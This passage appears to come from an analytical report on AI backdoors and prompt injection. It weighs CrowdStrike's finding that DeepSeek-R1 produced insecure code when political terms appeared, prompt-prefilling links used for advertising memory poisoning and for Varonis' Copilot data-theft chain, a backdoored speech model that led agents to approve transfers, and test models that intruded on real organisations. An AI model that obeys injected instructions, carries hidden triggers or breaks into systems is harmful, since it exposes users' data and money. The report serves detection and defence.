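The words were in the operator's system prompt. They might have the same effect in a user's request, but the main experiment didn't test that. The model also wrote code but didn't run it, so the result applies more directly to coding assistants than to agents.

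The 27.2% figure alone is fairly weak evidence. Each version of the line produced 250 responses, so the figure represents 68 vulnerable programs. If the baseline also rests on 250 responses, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.03, and 120 comparisons with the baseline would produce three or four results that strong by chance. The full data are probably more convincing. The number of versions is consistent with pairing each political term with 12 descriptions, which would give 3,000 responses per term. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several terms, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, but doesn't publish the overall rates for those terms or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

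The scoring adds some uncertainty. When a person checked 85 randomly chosen responses, the judging model had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, or about eight mistakes. Random mistakes would make a real difference look smaller. It would be worse if the political terms, which can appear in the code as names or comments, affected the judging model's scores, because that could create a false difference. Researchers could check this by replacing the terms with neutral ones in the finished code and scoring it again.

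In a follow-up, CrowdStrike used a longer prompt with several of the terms. The model built a working web app with a sign-up form and an admin panel, but anyone could open the panel. The app had severe flaws in every repetition, and in 35% of them it hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. An app for a football fan club had milder flaws. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. The refusals are a much bigger change in behaviour than the insecure code, but the user sees them immediately.

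CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this purpose may have taught the model to associate the terms with something bad, with worse code as a side effect. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

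The terms may instead be so rare in programming data that they distract the model, whatever their politics. One version of the line mentioned the Islamic State, which is a useful control for the political explanation because the name has bad associations far beyond China. If it harmed the code as much as "Falun Gong" did, Chinese politics would explain less of the effect, but CrowdStrike gives no figure for that version.

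Any of these causes, or a planted rule, could explain a correlation between words in the request and worse code. The small effect makes a deliberate backdoor less plausible. Matsuoka reports that vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold in the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, where the stated year was the trigger. An attacker would gain little from a phrase that leaves nearly three-quarters of the programs sound, though a cautious attacker might accept a weak effect because it is hard to prove. To establish that someone planted a backdoor, investigators would need either the poisoned training records or both an earlier version of the model without the effect and evidence of who changed the model and how.

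A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed the same pattern, often more strongly. But the same team tested it with the same method, and there seems to have been no independent replication or reply from DeepSeek. The observation would probably rate a B on Matsuoka's scale.

### Links that write the user's request

There is firmer evidence that outsiders can insert text into a user's request through links that prefill the prompt. Most major assistants accept these links, and some run the text immediately, as if the user had typed and sent it.

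Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies advertise through links that contain prompts for AI assistants. A website offers a button that promises an AI summary of the page. The button's link contains a prompt to summarize the page, but also to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft examined AI-related links from 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free tools let any website add such a button.

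These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many later recommendations changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time. After Microsoft added protections to its own Copilot, several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred.

*Reprompt* (2026), from the security company Varonis, describes a more serious case, a flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. When the target clicked a link to the genuine Copilot site, text in the link started an exchange between the assistant and a server that the researchers controlled. The server kept sending instructions even after the target closed the chat. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details from the chat history. This was a demonstration,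 and the sources don't describe any victims of real attackers.

According to The Next Web, Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The flaw didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, but Varonis later demonstrated SearchLeak, another one-click theft, against that version's search. In August 2026, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) disclosed another one-click flaw in Copilot Personal. United Nations University gives it a severity score of 8.8 and says it exposed data from connected services such as Gmail before a patch closed it. The patches fixed particular flaws but left open the general route, a link that fills in the request.

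None of these cases involved a backdoor, because the links carried open instructions and the models that obeyed them were unaltered. The advertising links are somewhat more like a backdoor, because an assistant that saves the instruction can apply it to later questions on the same topic. Microsoft shows this with a fictional website, but doesn't count how often it happened to real users.

### Why a backdoor could go unreported

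A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase causes no incident until someone uses the phrase. Until then, the only evidence of it is in the model's weights or the agent's memory or instructions. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind the ten-neuron backdoor, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the originals. An operator who has only the altered copy can't do this.

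After an attack, the log may show an ordinary request followed by a harmful action. A prompt injection, a poisoned memory or a model mistake could leave the same record. To tell these causes apart, investigators need the full prompt, the exact model, the memory and the tool definitions to repeat the run with and without the suspected phrase. Matsuoka recommends that operators keep such records where the agent can't alter them. These records may still lack some of the evidence. In the first Copilot flaw, the later instructions came from the attacker's server, so monitoring software on the victim's computer couldn't detect them.

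In an experiment at Imperial College London, researchers backdoored a speech-to-text model so that it added a request for a $5,000 transfer whenever one particular person spoke (Help Net Security, *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*, 2026). The model did so more than nine times out of ten. Unaltered agents in a simulated bank then read the transcripts, and those running on Claude Opus made the transfer about four times in five. An investigator who looked only at the agents' logs would conclude that the customer had asked for the money, even if the logs were complete.

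Victims may not notice an attack. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity tests and found six runs in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Matsuoka reports that two organisations Anthropic contacted had not detected the activity. These intrusions came from badly isolated tests, not backdoors, and they became public because Anthropic checked its own records and disclosed them, whereas someone who plants a backdoor would have no reason to disclose the attack.

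Searches for known attacks can miss backdoors triggered by phrases in a user's request. Microsoft advises security teams to look for prefilled links that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", but an innocuous trigger phrase would contain neither. Incident databases can also introduce errors. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at over 50, but that is apparently the number of prompts, which came from 31 companies.

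A rough calculation shows how little the absence of reports reveals about secret phrases. Suppose that 500 deployed agents contain such a backdoor and that attackers use 10% of them in a year. Victims notice a fifth of those attacks, investigators trace a tenth of the noticed ones to a planted rule, and half of the traced cases become public. This gives

$$500 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

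public cases a year on average, and about a 61% chance of none at all if the cases are independent. The inputs are invented, but none of them seems absurd.

Ordinary users would repeatedly set off backdoors with everyday triggers. The lack of reports is therefore evidence against widespread backdoors of this kind with drastic payloads, but much weaker evidence against those with mild payloads, such as a preference for one brand.

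Estimating how common backdoors are requires knowing how many systems have been examined. Such a count exists for agent skills. Matsuoka cites a study in which Liu and colleagues analysed 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious, though their screening may have missed others. No comparable count exists for backdoored models, and Matsuoka lists a large screening of public models among the most useful next steps. If researchers scanned 300 randomly chosen models with a perfect scanner and found nothing, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain a backdoor. If the scanner caught only one backdoor in ten, they could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10%.
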